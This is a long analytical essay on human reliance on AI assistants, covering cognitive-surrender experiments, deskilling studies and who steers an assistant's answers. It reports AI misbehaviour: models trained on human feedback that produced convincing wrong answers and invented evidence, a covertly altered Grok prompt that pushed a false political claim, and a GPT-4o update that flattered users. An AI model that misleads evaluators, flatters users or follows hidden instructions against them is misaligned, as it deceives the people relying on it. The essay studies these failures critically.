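Psychologists can estimate *d* and *f* by giving people an assistant that is sometimes wrong on purpose. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people and hypotheses registered in advance. They used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

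In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had one solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. These rates are rough estimates of *d* and *f*.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*: adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. People followed about four in five wrong answers, but that figure probably exaggerates the surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves. Most unaided answers were wrong too, so many who followed the chatbot would have made a mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large. People with a chatbot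 were also more confident (77.0% on average, against 65.3% without one), although about half of its answers were wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also overrode fewer of its right answers (7.8%, compared with 12.4%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But when the chatbot was wrong, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they did without it.

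People who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. When they had only 30 seconds per puzzle, they rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, so most rejections didn't lead to a correct answer. Similarly, a tenant who spots a false quotation an hour before his deadline can delete it but may have nothing to replace it with.

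Rejecting an answer without having a better one is often right, but AI seems to make people less willing to do it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose details that are probably missing from most text online, and the AI model they used got them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6%. In a later experiment that did not pay participants for accuracy, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

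Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants won money for correct answers, lost money for wrong ones and saw a reminder of this before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. They also consulted the AI less and got more answers right than people who had AI but no money at stake. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages.

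These experiments isolate the effect of bad advice, so they don't show that people are wrong to consult AI in general. If an assistant has usually been right, its guess about a film the user can't remember is better than nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues also asked questions whose answers people could do little to check. By contrast, the tenant can look up his statute, and a false quotation could cost him more than ten cents. But the results do suggest that leaving a claim out, a useful response to uncertainty, becomes less common once an answer is on the screen.

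### How well people judge their own results

A person who overrates the work they do with AI has less reason to check it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study, a large sample averaged 9.45 on the same test without AI, so ChatGPT probably helped, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

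ChatGPT alone solved an average of 13.65 problems, slightly more than the people who used it, but participants believed it would have solved 17.74. Their overconfidence may therefore have come partly from overestimating ChatGPT rather than themselves. If so, telling people how often the assistant gets such problems right could correct some of it.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a second study by the same group, with 452 participants, some of whom worked without AI. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that the researchers promised participants extra pay for judging their own performance accurately, which makes it less likely that they judged carelessly. Both accounts cover the published version of the research. In ordinary tests, low scorers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, the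 effect shrank or disappeared, and strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by about the same amount.

In the 2024 draft, people with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rate their own knowledge and skills, and someone who overrates themselves there is likely to overestimate their test score too. Konigsberg therefore goes too far in taking the finding as a sign that knowing how AI works does not protect people from the illusion of having done the thinking themselves, and may even strengthen that illusion. The finding is a reason not to rely on self-declared experts to check an assistant, but it does not show that teaching people about AI makes them worse at checking one.

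In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident, so low confidence can be some warning of a mistake. But they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so they couldn't use their confidence to judge whether it had misled them.

### When training rewards persuasion

An assistant's training can also make its errors harder to see. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this process rewards answers for being convincing.

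*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary training with human feedback made models' wrong answers harder for people to catch. In the study, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, so *d*, the share of wrong answers they caught, fell from 59% to about 35%. In programming, the share of wrong outputs accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models sometimes invented evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

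Later work has undermined this as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the program cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The second model, which was supposed to reward good answers, never saw the stories, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not tell whether they were correct.

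Chandna and colleagues repaired one version of the reading task and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, so the model was no longer becoming less accurate as its score from the second model rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or test the other versions. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. Their result makes the original percentages a poor guide to commercial assistants, but those percentages still illustrate what can happen when approval comes from someone who has not seen the evidence, such as a tenant who gives a thumbs-up to legal advice he hasn't checked.

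### What designers can change

Designers have several ways to help users catch errors. They act on different steps and have different costs.

| Remedy | How it is meant to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable sources | Gives the user something to compare the answer with | Reading time, and citations that may themselves be wrong |
| Stated uncertainty | Shows which answers deserve suspicion | False reassurance if the stated confidence is too high |
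| The user's answer first | Gives the user a judgement of their own to compare | Effort, with little benefit to someone who has no idea |
| A second independent model | Raises suspicion when the two disagree | Extra expense, false alarms and the work of settling disagreements |
| Deliberate friction | Interrupts automatic acceptance | Delay and annoyance, even when the answer is right |

The case for checkable sources is the clearest because they can improve sensitivity. But they are only a partial remedy if the user has to read and interpret them, and the physicians' false reliance occurred even with cited passages available. More explanation may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent did during a computer task. People given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers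 then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

People may miss errors because a coherent explanation satisfies their desire for a definite answer, so they stop looking for problems, as *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues. For quotations, software could avoid much of this by comparing the assistant's wording with the official text and highlighting every difference. The tenant would then only need to decide whether the differences matter.

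Telling users about uncertainty works only if they can act on the information. The usual notice that an assistant can make mistakes doesn't include how often it makes them or on which questions. *Verification Learning Theory* predicts that such a notice will have a small effect that fades as users see the assistant being right, and suggests that a specific, credible error rate would work better. This prediction comes from a model of how people learn, not from measurements.

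The wording of an assistant's disagreement also affects whether users notice an error. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. The responses contradicted the statement explicitly, contradicted it indirectly, agreed with it before raising a doubt, or simply agreed. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. An assistant that tells a tenant his legal theory is "an interesting approach, although courts may differ" could easily leave him believing it.

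Asking users for their own answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's. The experts in *EduPanel* had their own ratings, and the AI misdirected only 17% of those they revised after seeing a planted error. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's ratings first, so it isn't clear how much the experts' earlier judgement protected them. Showing an answer only when users ask for it seems to do little, since people in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues rarely declined to answer either way. A tenant who has never read a housing statute has no useful first answer to give, so asking for one suits people who already know something about the subject.

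Checking a second model's answer can alert users to errors they would not have suspected. Marcoccia and colleagues also put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, but they were frequently right on the others, so comparing one of them with the model in the experiments would have exposed many of its errors. Xu and colleagues warn that systems built from several similar models tend to settle on a shared answer even when it is wrong. They propose making one model the devil's advocate and showing users the disagreement. They cite research in which an AI critic improved people's critical thinking, but their own design is a proposal. Users would still have to decide which model to believe, and a confident devil's advocate could talk them out of a correct answer.

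*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before they accept advice, can help them evaluate it more critically. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people doing AI-assisted writing had to respond to at least one prompt before they could continue. The prompts were about the assumptions behind the AI's plan or what would happen if something changed. There were no right or wrong responses, so prompts like these are easy to add to any product, but users can also type anything and move on.

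Shaw and Nave's combination of payments and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, a larger measured effect than most of these remedies have had. But it is hard to use outside a laboratory, because a provider that knew straight away that a quotation was false could correct it. Feedback is more practical in training exercises, where someone already knows the answers.

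### The objection to friction

Friction annoys people, and it can make them less accurate. If the assistant is more accurate than its user, extra thought gives the user more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people working with ChatGPT scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT did alone, which is consistent with this concern. In the film experiments, participants who consulted the AI less did better only because it was nearly always wrong, and with a good assistant, consulting it less would have led to fewer correct answers.

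The objection is strongest against friction that only makes users more doubtful. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong and the provider adds an "Are you sure?" pop-up. Users then flag 30% of wrong answers instead of 10%, but also 5% of correct answers instead of 1%. They catch four more errors and reject about 39 more correct answers. Unless missing an error is at least about ten times as bad as losing a correct answer, the pop-up does more harm than good, even before counting the annoyance.

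Friction can do better if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones when they had incentives and feedback, so people can check answers more closely without rejecting more right ones. But these participants got feedback on correctness after every puzzle, which a pop-up alone doesn't provide. An interruption is easier to justify when it includes evidence, such as the official text of a statute.

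Xu and colleagues distinguish friction that helps with the task from annoyances such as cluttered screens and slow responses, and they accept that effortless design is reasonable for unimportant lookups. A designer can also limit the number of interruptions. A tenant who saw twenty warnings in one evening would learn to click them away. A single screen that marks the differences before he files might take him ten minutes, and he could skip it if he had already checked.

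## How the skill to check is kept or lost

A tenant who checks an assistant's quotation against the official text has to read legal English well enough to see which differences matter. He gets that ability by reading statutes, and he will read fewer of them once an assistant does it for him. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability because a tool now does the work that exercised it. It can reinforce itself, because as his reading gets worse, checking becomes slower and more tiresome, which tempts him to hand over more of the work.

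*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 science and engineering students, calls this loop a cognitive debt cycle, but presents it only as a possibility. Students who were further along in their studies, or had used AI for longer, did not automatically use it more responsibly. The survey asked about students' habits, so it cannot show that anyone's ability fell.

### A simple model of practice and decay

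Let *s* be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and *p* the share of the work they do unaided. Let *a* be the rate at which unaided work builds skill and *δ* the rate at which skill decays when the AI does the work. Each week, skill rises by *ap*(1 − *s*), so people with the most to learn gain the most, and falls by *δ*(1 − *p*)*s*, so people with the most skill lose the most. The two cancel out when

*s* = *ap* / (*ap* + *δ*(1 − *p*)).

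If *a* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.02, values invented for illustration, someone who does half of the work unaided settles at a skill of about 0.83, and someone who does a tenth unaided settles at about 0.36. A person who went from half to a tenth might not notice the decline for months, because their skill would still be about 0.70 after 12 weeks and 0.47 after a year. Extra practice helps most when someone has been doing very little. Going from 10% unaided work to 20% raises the final level from 0.36 to 0.56, while going from 50% to 60% raises it only from 0.83 to 0.88.

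The loop appears once *p* depends on *s*. Suppose a person does half of the work unaided while their skill is above 0.6, but only a tenth once it is lower, because the work has become a chore. Their skill can then settle at either 0.83 or 0.36, depending on where it starts. If a busy period made an expert delegate nine-tenths of the work for about 24 weeks, their skill would drop from 0.83 to below 0.6 and keep falling after the busy period ended. A beginner with the same habits would never get past 0.36.

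The model's biggest omission is that people can learn from the AI itself. If work done with AI also builds skill, at a rate *b*, the final level becomes

*s* = (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)) / (*ap* + (*b* + *δ*)(1 − *p*)).

If *b* = 0.02, so that aided work teaches a fifth as much as unaided work, the skill of a person who does only a tenth of the work unaided settles at 0.61 instead of 0.36. The result therefore depends heavily on whether *b* is close to zero, which depends on how people use the AI. A published model, *Cognitive Debt* (2026), deals with this by counting only the work that people outsource. It excludes using AI purely as a tutor or to verify one's own reasoning, and it treats deliberate practice as a separate choice from ordinary work.

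The simple model also treats skill as one thing, although a programmer can forget a language's punctuation and still be good at finding bugs. And it uses the same rate of decay for everyone, but an ability built up over decades may well last longer than one learned last month.

### People who had the skill and stop using it

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers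 compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies as before. Doctors in a hurry may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. After AI was introduced, the detection rate with it switched on was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a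 few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a hint that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. A change in the patients or the workload could also explain the lower rate.

If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and they still did nearly half of the diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. The researchers argue that the passage of time cannot explain the result because such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument also counts against deskilling. A lapse of attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and Romańczyk made a similar guess about overreliance to Fortune (2025). Someone who is used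 to seeing a box around each growth may search less thoroughly without the boxes.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before, during and after the period when they used AI.

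| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last, but almost none of it remained in the later phase once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The unadjusted figure of 36.3% overstates the lasting gain, because the doctors who usually found fewer polyps did few of the colonoscopies in that phase. The study therefore found neither deskilling nor any measurable learning.

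The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, since the trial's confidence interval for these doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

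Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may improve for other reasons over that time. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. The simple model predicts the greatest loss in doctors who use AI in every examination for years, but none of these studies followed such doctors.

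### People who never acquire it

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. They were not significantly faster at the tasks, though all of them finished the second one and four of the 26 programmers without the assistant did not.

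The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers need this skill to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Most participants had at least four years of programming experience, so experienced programmers can also fail to acquire a skill.

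Those who had the assistant used it in very different ways:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
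| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those with no AI, so using an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning. But participants chose their own approach, and the curious ones may have learned more whichever approach they took. The groups were also very small.

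The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results don't show how much anyone remembered a month later. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which favours delegation. InfoQ (2026) reports the writer Tom Smykowski's objection that the study shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, so the result isn't evidence that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. InfoQ also quotes another group of researchers who concluded that one way of using a language model might not harm students' performance and could even help.

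*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a basic chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version called GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the basic chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Among GPT Tutor users, this harm essentially disappeared. The experiment covered one subject and used a model that is now old. A newer model might explain mathematics better, but it would also be better at doing students' homework for them.

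*Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the students who had used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. People who don't notice that they have stopped learning have no reason to change their habits, so the loop can continue.

*PAUSE* (2026) describes a non-experimental analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests. This fits the results from Turkey, but a comparison over time can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes in schools during those years.

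The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is also one of the weakest as evidence of lost ability. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. *PAUSE* reports that people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. But lower brain activity while ChatGPT writes the essay may only show that people were doing less of the work.

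ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, and this is the finding that matters for deskilling. However, only 18 people took part in that last session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), so a few unusual participants could have produced the result. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation. A convincing test would measure how well a larger group writes unaided before and after months of using ChatGPT.

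### People for whom the skill no longer matters

Some skills are not worth keeping. Konigsberg accepts that using a calculator doesn't usually erode a person's mathematical reasoning, and few people regret being slow at long division. Calculators hardly ever make mistakes, they are cheap and easy to replace, and typing errors often give absurd results that a person can spot without redoing the sum. A skill matters much less if someone who lost it could still notice harmful errors and cope without the tool.

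Shen and Tamkin made this kind of judgement when they designed their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, because a programmer can fix a punctuation mistake with a quick search, and kept questions on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. Likewise, a tenant can safely forget how to format a legal citation, but not how to tell whether a statute covers his kind of tenancy.

It is harder to justify dropping a skill that people need in order to learn another. If programmers learn to debug by making mistakes and fixing them, an assistant that prevents the mistakes also removes that practice. Writing code by hand could then remain useful as training even after it stops being useful as a job. The case for dropping a skill is strongest for experts, who have already learned what they needed from it.

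### Designs that keep people in practice

Giving hints before answers has the best evidence, because Bastani and colleagues tested it in a large experiment. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but its users did only about as well as students who had no AI. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a stricter design for teaching argumentative writing, which questions students about their drafts and does not write or rewrite any text. A student can get around it by opening an ordinary chatbot. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about a quarter in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

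An assistant that does the work and explains it only if the user asks interferes less. The two programmers who used AI this way scored 86% and took only four and a half minutes longer than the people who delegated everything. But users have to ask for the explanations, and those in a hurry usually won't. To find out whether the explanations themselves help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for them.

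Scheduled unaided work means deliberately doing some tasks without AI. In the simple model, it raises *p*, while hints and explanations raise *b*. There is little direct evidence that it works, though it is the obvious remedy for someone who already has a skill. The closest thing to a trial is the Polish study, where the AI was off on some days and the doctors' detection rate on those days still fell. If their problem was attention, days without AI may do little unless doctors treat them as practice and learn what they missed.

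Turning off a useful tool so that its users can practise without it can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital with similar results turned the AI off one day a week to maintain its doctors' skills, it would miss more growths in that day's patients. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, with no patient at risk. Similarly, a law clinic could plant false quotations in old cases and ask trainees to find them.

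Beginners and experts need different settings. Hints help a student who has never solved an equation, but they would only annoy an accountant who has solved thousands and is working to a deadline. The accountant would benefit more from an occasional unaided exercise at a time she chooses.

### Who decides which skills to keep

Practice takes time, and those who pay for it often don't benefit from it. A hospital that schedules exercises pays for them now, but another hospital may benefit years later. A software company may be glad to have its new programmers delegate everything to AI until it needs someone to find a bug that the AI can't. Providers usually earn more when people use their products more, so they have little commercial reason to encourage unaided work. Users have the strongest interest in keeping their own abilities, but they may misjudge those abilities, as the overoptimistic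 students in Turkey did.

When a failure would hurt other people, the profession has a good claim to decide. In 2019 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling, and this year it published a curriculum for using AI safely in endoscopy. A society like this can compare results across hospitals, and unlike a single hospital, it doesn't lose money to a competitor when it asks for more practice.

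Schools have to decide for children, who can't yet know which abilities they will want. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) treats remembering and understanding as fundamental in every subject. It also reports that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without support from a teacher or the software. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

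Adults who act only for themselves should normally decide for themselves how much of the checking skill to keep. A tenant who expects to go to court once in his life has little reason to master housing law. He needs to recognise when an answer is worth checking, and he can rely on a legal aid office for the rest of the skill. A software company faces a similar choice about how many of its programmers need to understand the code, and which parts. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* notes that the researcher Storey calls a team's fading shared understanding of its own system "cognitive debt".

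Leaving a skill to specialists works only as long as new specialists learn it. Legal aid lawyers start with simple cases, which are also the easiest to hand to an AI. If an office delegates all of them, it will save time for some years, but once its senior lawyers retire, nobody left will be able to check the AI's work.

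## Who controls what an assistant says, and how a user could know

A tenant whose heating has failed asks the chat assistant on his property manager's website whether he can withhold rent until someone repairs it. The assistant tells him to keep paying and file a maintenance request. This may be sound advice, since withholding rent can get a tenant evicted, but it may also leave out a legal remedy, an omission that would benefit the property manager. A tenant who reads statutes well can check the answer, but he is more likely to look for an omission if he knows that someone would benefit from one.

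### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It calls whoever sets the goals an *entity* and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a *system*. An entity can be a person, a company or a looser group, and one entity can be part of another's system. A delivery driver, for example, has his own goals but is also part of the system his employer uses to deliver parcels.

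At least three parties have goals for the answer about the heating. The tenant wants a warm home without risking eviction, the property manager wants its rent, and the provider wants to keep the property manager as a customer. All of them use the same assistant, so there may be no single answer to who controls it. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who has it and at what level. The property manager may control which subjects the assistant discusses without controlling how the model reasons. The tenant may control neither and still get what he wants if he finds the statute and the repair gets done.

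On their account, an entity needs four things to be in control:

- It can set goals and change them.
- It has a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- It has *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the different parts of its system agree well enough with its own.

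A hidden instruction not to discuss withholding rent would damage the tenant's control in two of these ways. He would be relying on a tool that works partly against him, and he couldn't sense it. He could still phone a lawyer, but nothing on the screen would prompt him to. Chin and colleagues point out that a truck driver doesn't design his brakes and can only use them, check them or report a fault. Users of an assistant are in much the same position, though an assistant is harder to check than brakes are.

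Chin and colleagues' definition leaves unclear whether a provider that could change an answer, but never does, controls it. They define control as an ability, but also describe being in control as a state that requires someone to act. Pettit would say that the provider has standby control. It is safer for users to ask who is able to change an answer, because they can't tell when someone starts doing so.

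### Where someone can steer the answer

Before the user's question, a model usually receives a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the provider, the deployer or both. The software may then add stored facts about the user and the text of documents or web pages. The table traces the heating answer from the model's training to the user's screen.

| Point of steering | Who can change it | What the user sees | What would confirm it |
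|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer, usually the provider | A model name, perhaps with a version | Training records, or tests of the model before and after |
| Published rules | The developer | A public document | A comparison of the rules with the training and the model's behaviour |
| Hidden instructions | The deployer and the provider | Usually nothing | The full text that the model received with the question |
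| Assistant memory | The provider and the user, sometimes the deployer | A settings page with some of the stored facts | A record of which facts went into this answer |
| Search and ranking | The provider, a search company, and anyone who writes pages to rank well | Links to some of the sources | The full list of results, including those the assistant left out |
| Advertising | The provider and its advertisers | A label on the advertisement | The code and data that connect advertising to answers |
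| Unannounced updates | The provider | Sometimes a release note, afterwards | Dated versions, and the same test questions asked repeatedly |
| Government orders | Legislatures, courts and agencies | A refusal, a vague answer or nothing | The law or order itself |

Hidden instructions are the easiest of these to change. Someone at the property manager could rewrite them in a few minutes, while retraining a model takes specialists and a lot of computing power. The property manager can also choose which documents the assistant searches, and limiting them to its own leaflets may have the same effect as an instruction.

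Laws that shape an assistant's answers are often public. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values". But a user who gets an evasive answer can't tell from its wording whether the cause is the law, a cautious company or a gap in the training data. The cause is even harder to identify if the company is following an order it is forbidden to disclose.

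A single answer is weak evidence of steering at any of these points. Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 10% chance that the property manager has told its assistant not to mention rent remedies. The assistant leaves them out 90% of the time with that instruction and 30% of the time without it (the numbers are invented). One omission should raise his estimate from 10% to 25%. If he asks in five fresh conversations and the assistant leaves them out every time, his estimate should rise to about 96%.

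This calculation compares only two explanations, though. A model that never learned about the remedy would also leave it out every time. The tenant could ask the provider's own public assistant the same question, since it doesn't have the property manager's instructions. If that assistant mentions the remedy and both products use the same model, he has better reason to suspect the property manager, but he may not be able to find out whether the models are the same.

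### The altered instructions for Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it made false statements about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault because the statements had nothing to do with their questions.

IT-Online quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of the company's policies and values. xAI dated the change to the early hours of 14 May and published the statement two days later, as The Decoder (2025) reports. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised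 to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

For a few hours, one unnamed person had more control over Grok's answers than the company's rules allowed. Users discovered it only because the instruction also affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, many people would have taken the answers for an ordinary mistake or for Grok's usual view. An instruction to leave something out, such as a tenant's legal remedy, would have been even harder to notice.

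Some users asked Grok what had happened, and it replied that its instructions told it to accept the claim of genocide as real. That explanation was plausible, but a language model can invent an explanation of its own behaviour as easily as it invents a quotation. An assistant's answer about its instructions can provide a lead, but it needs confirmation from another source.

Publishing the prompts helps, mainly by letting outsiders criticise the instructions that a company admits to. According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that published theirs in May 2025, and readers could see that xAI had told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". But a file on GitHub doesn't prove that the running system uses the same text. The file would be least reliable when someone evades the review process, as on 14 May, because that person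 is unlikely to publish the change.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, none of which OpenAI had intended. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the update, describes how ordinary product decisions can steer answers in a direction that nobody chose.

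OpenAI's training combines several *reward signals*, which score a response on things such as whether it is correct, safe or liked by users. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.54. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The change happens when the ratings' weight passes about 43%. Someone could raise the weight that far to listen to users more, without wanting to make the model dishonest.

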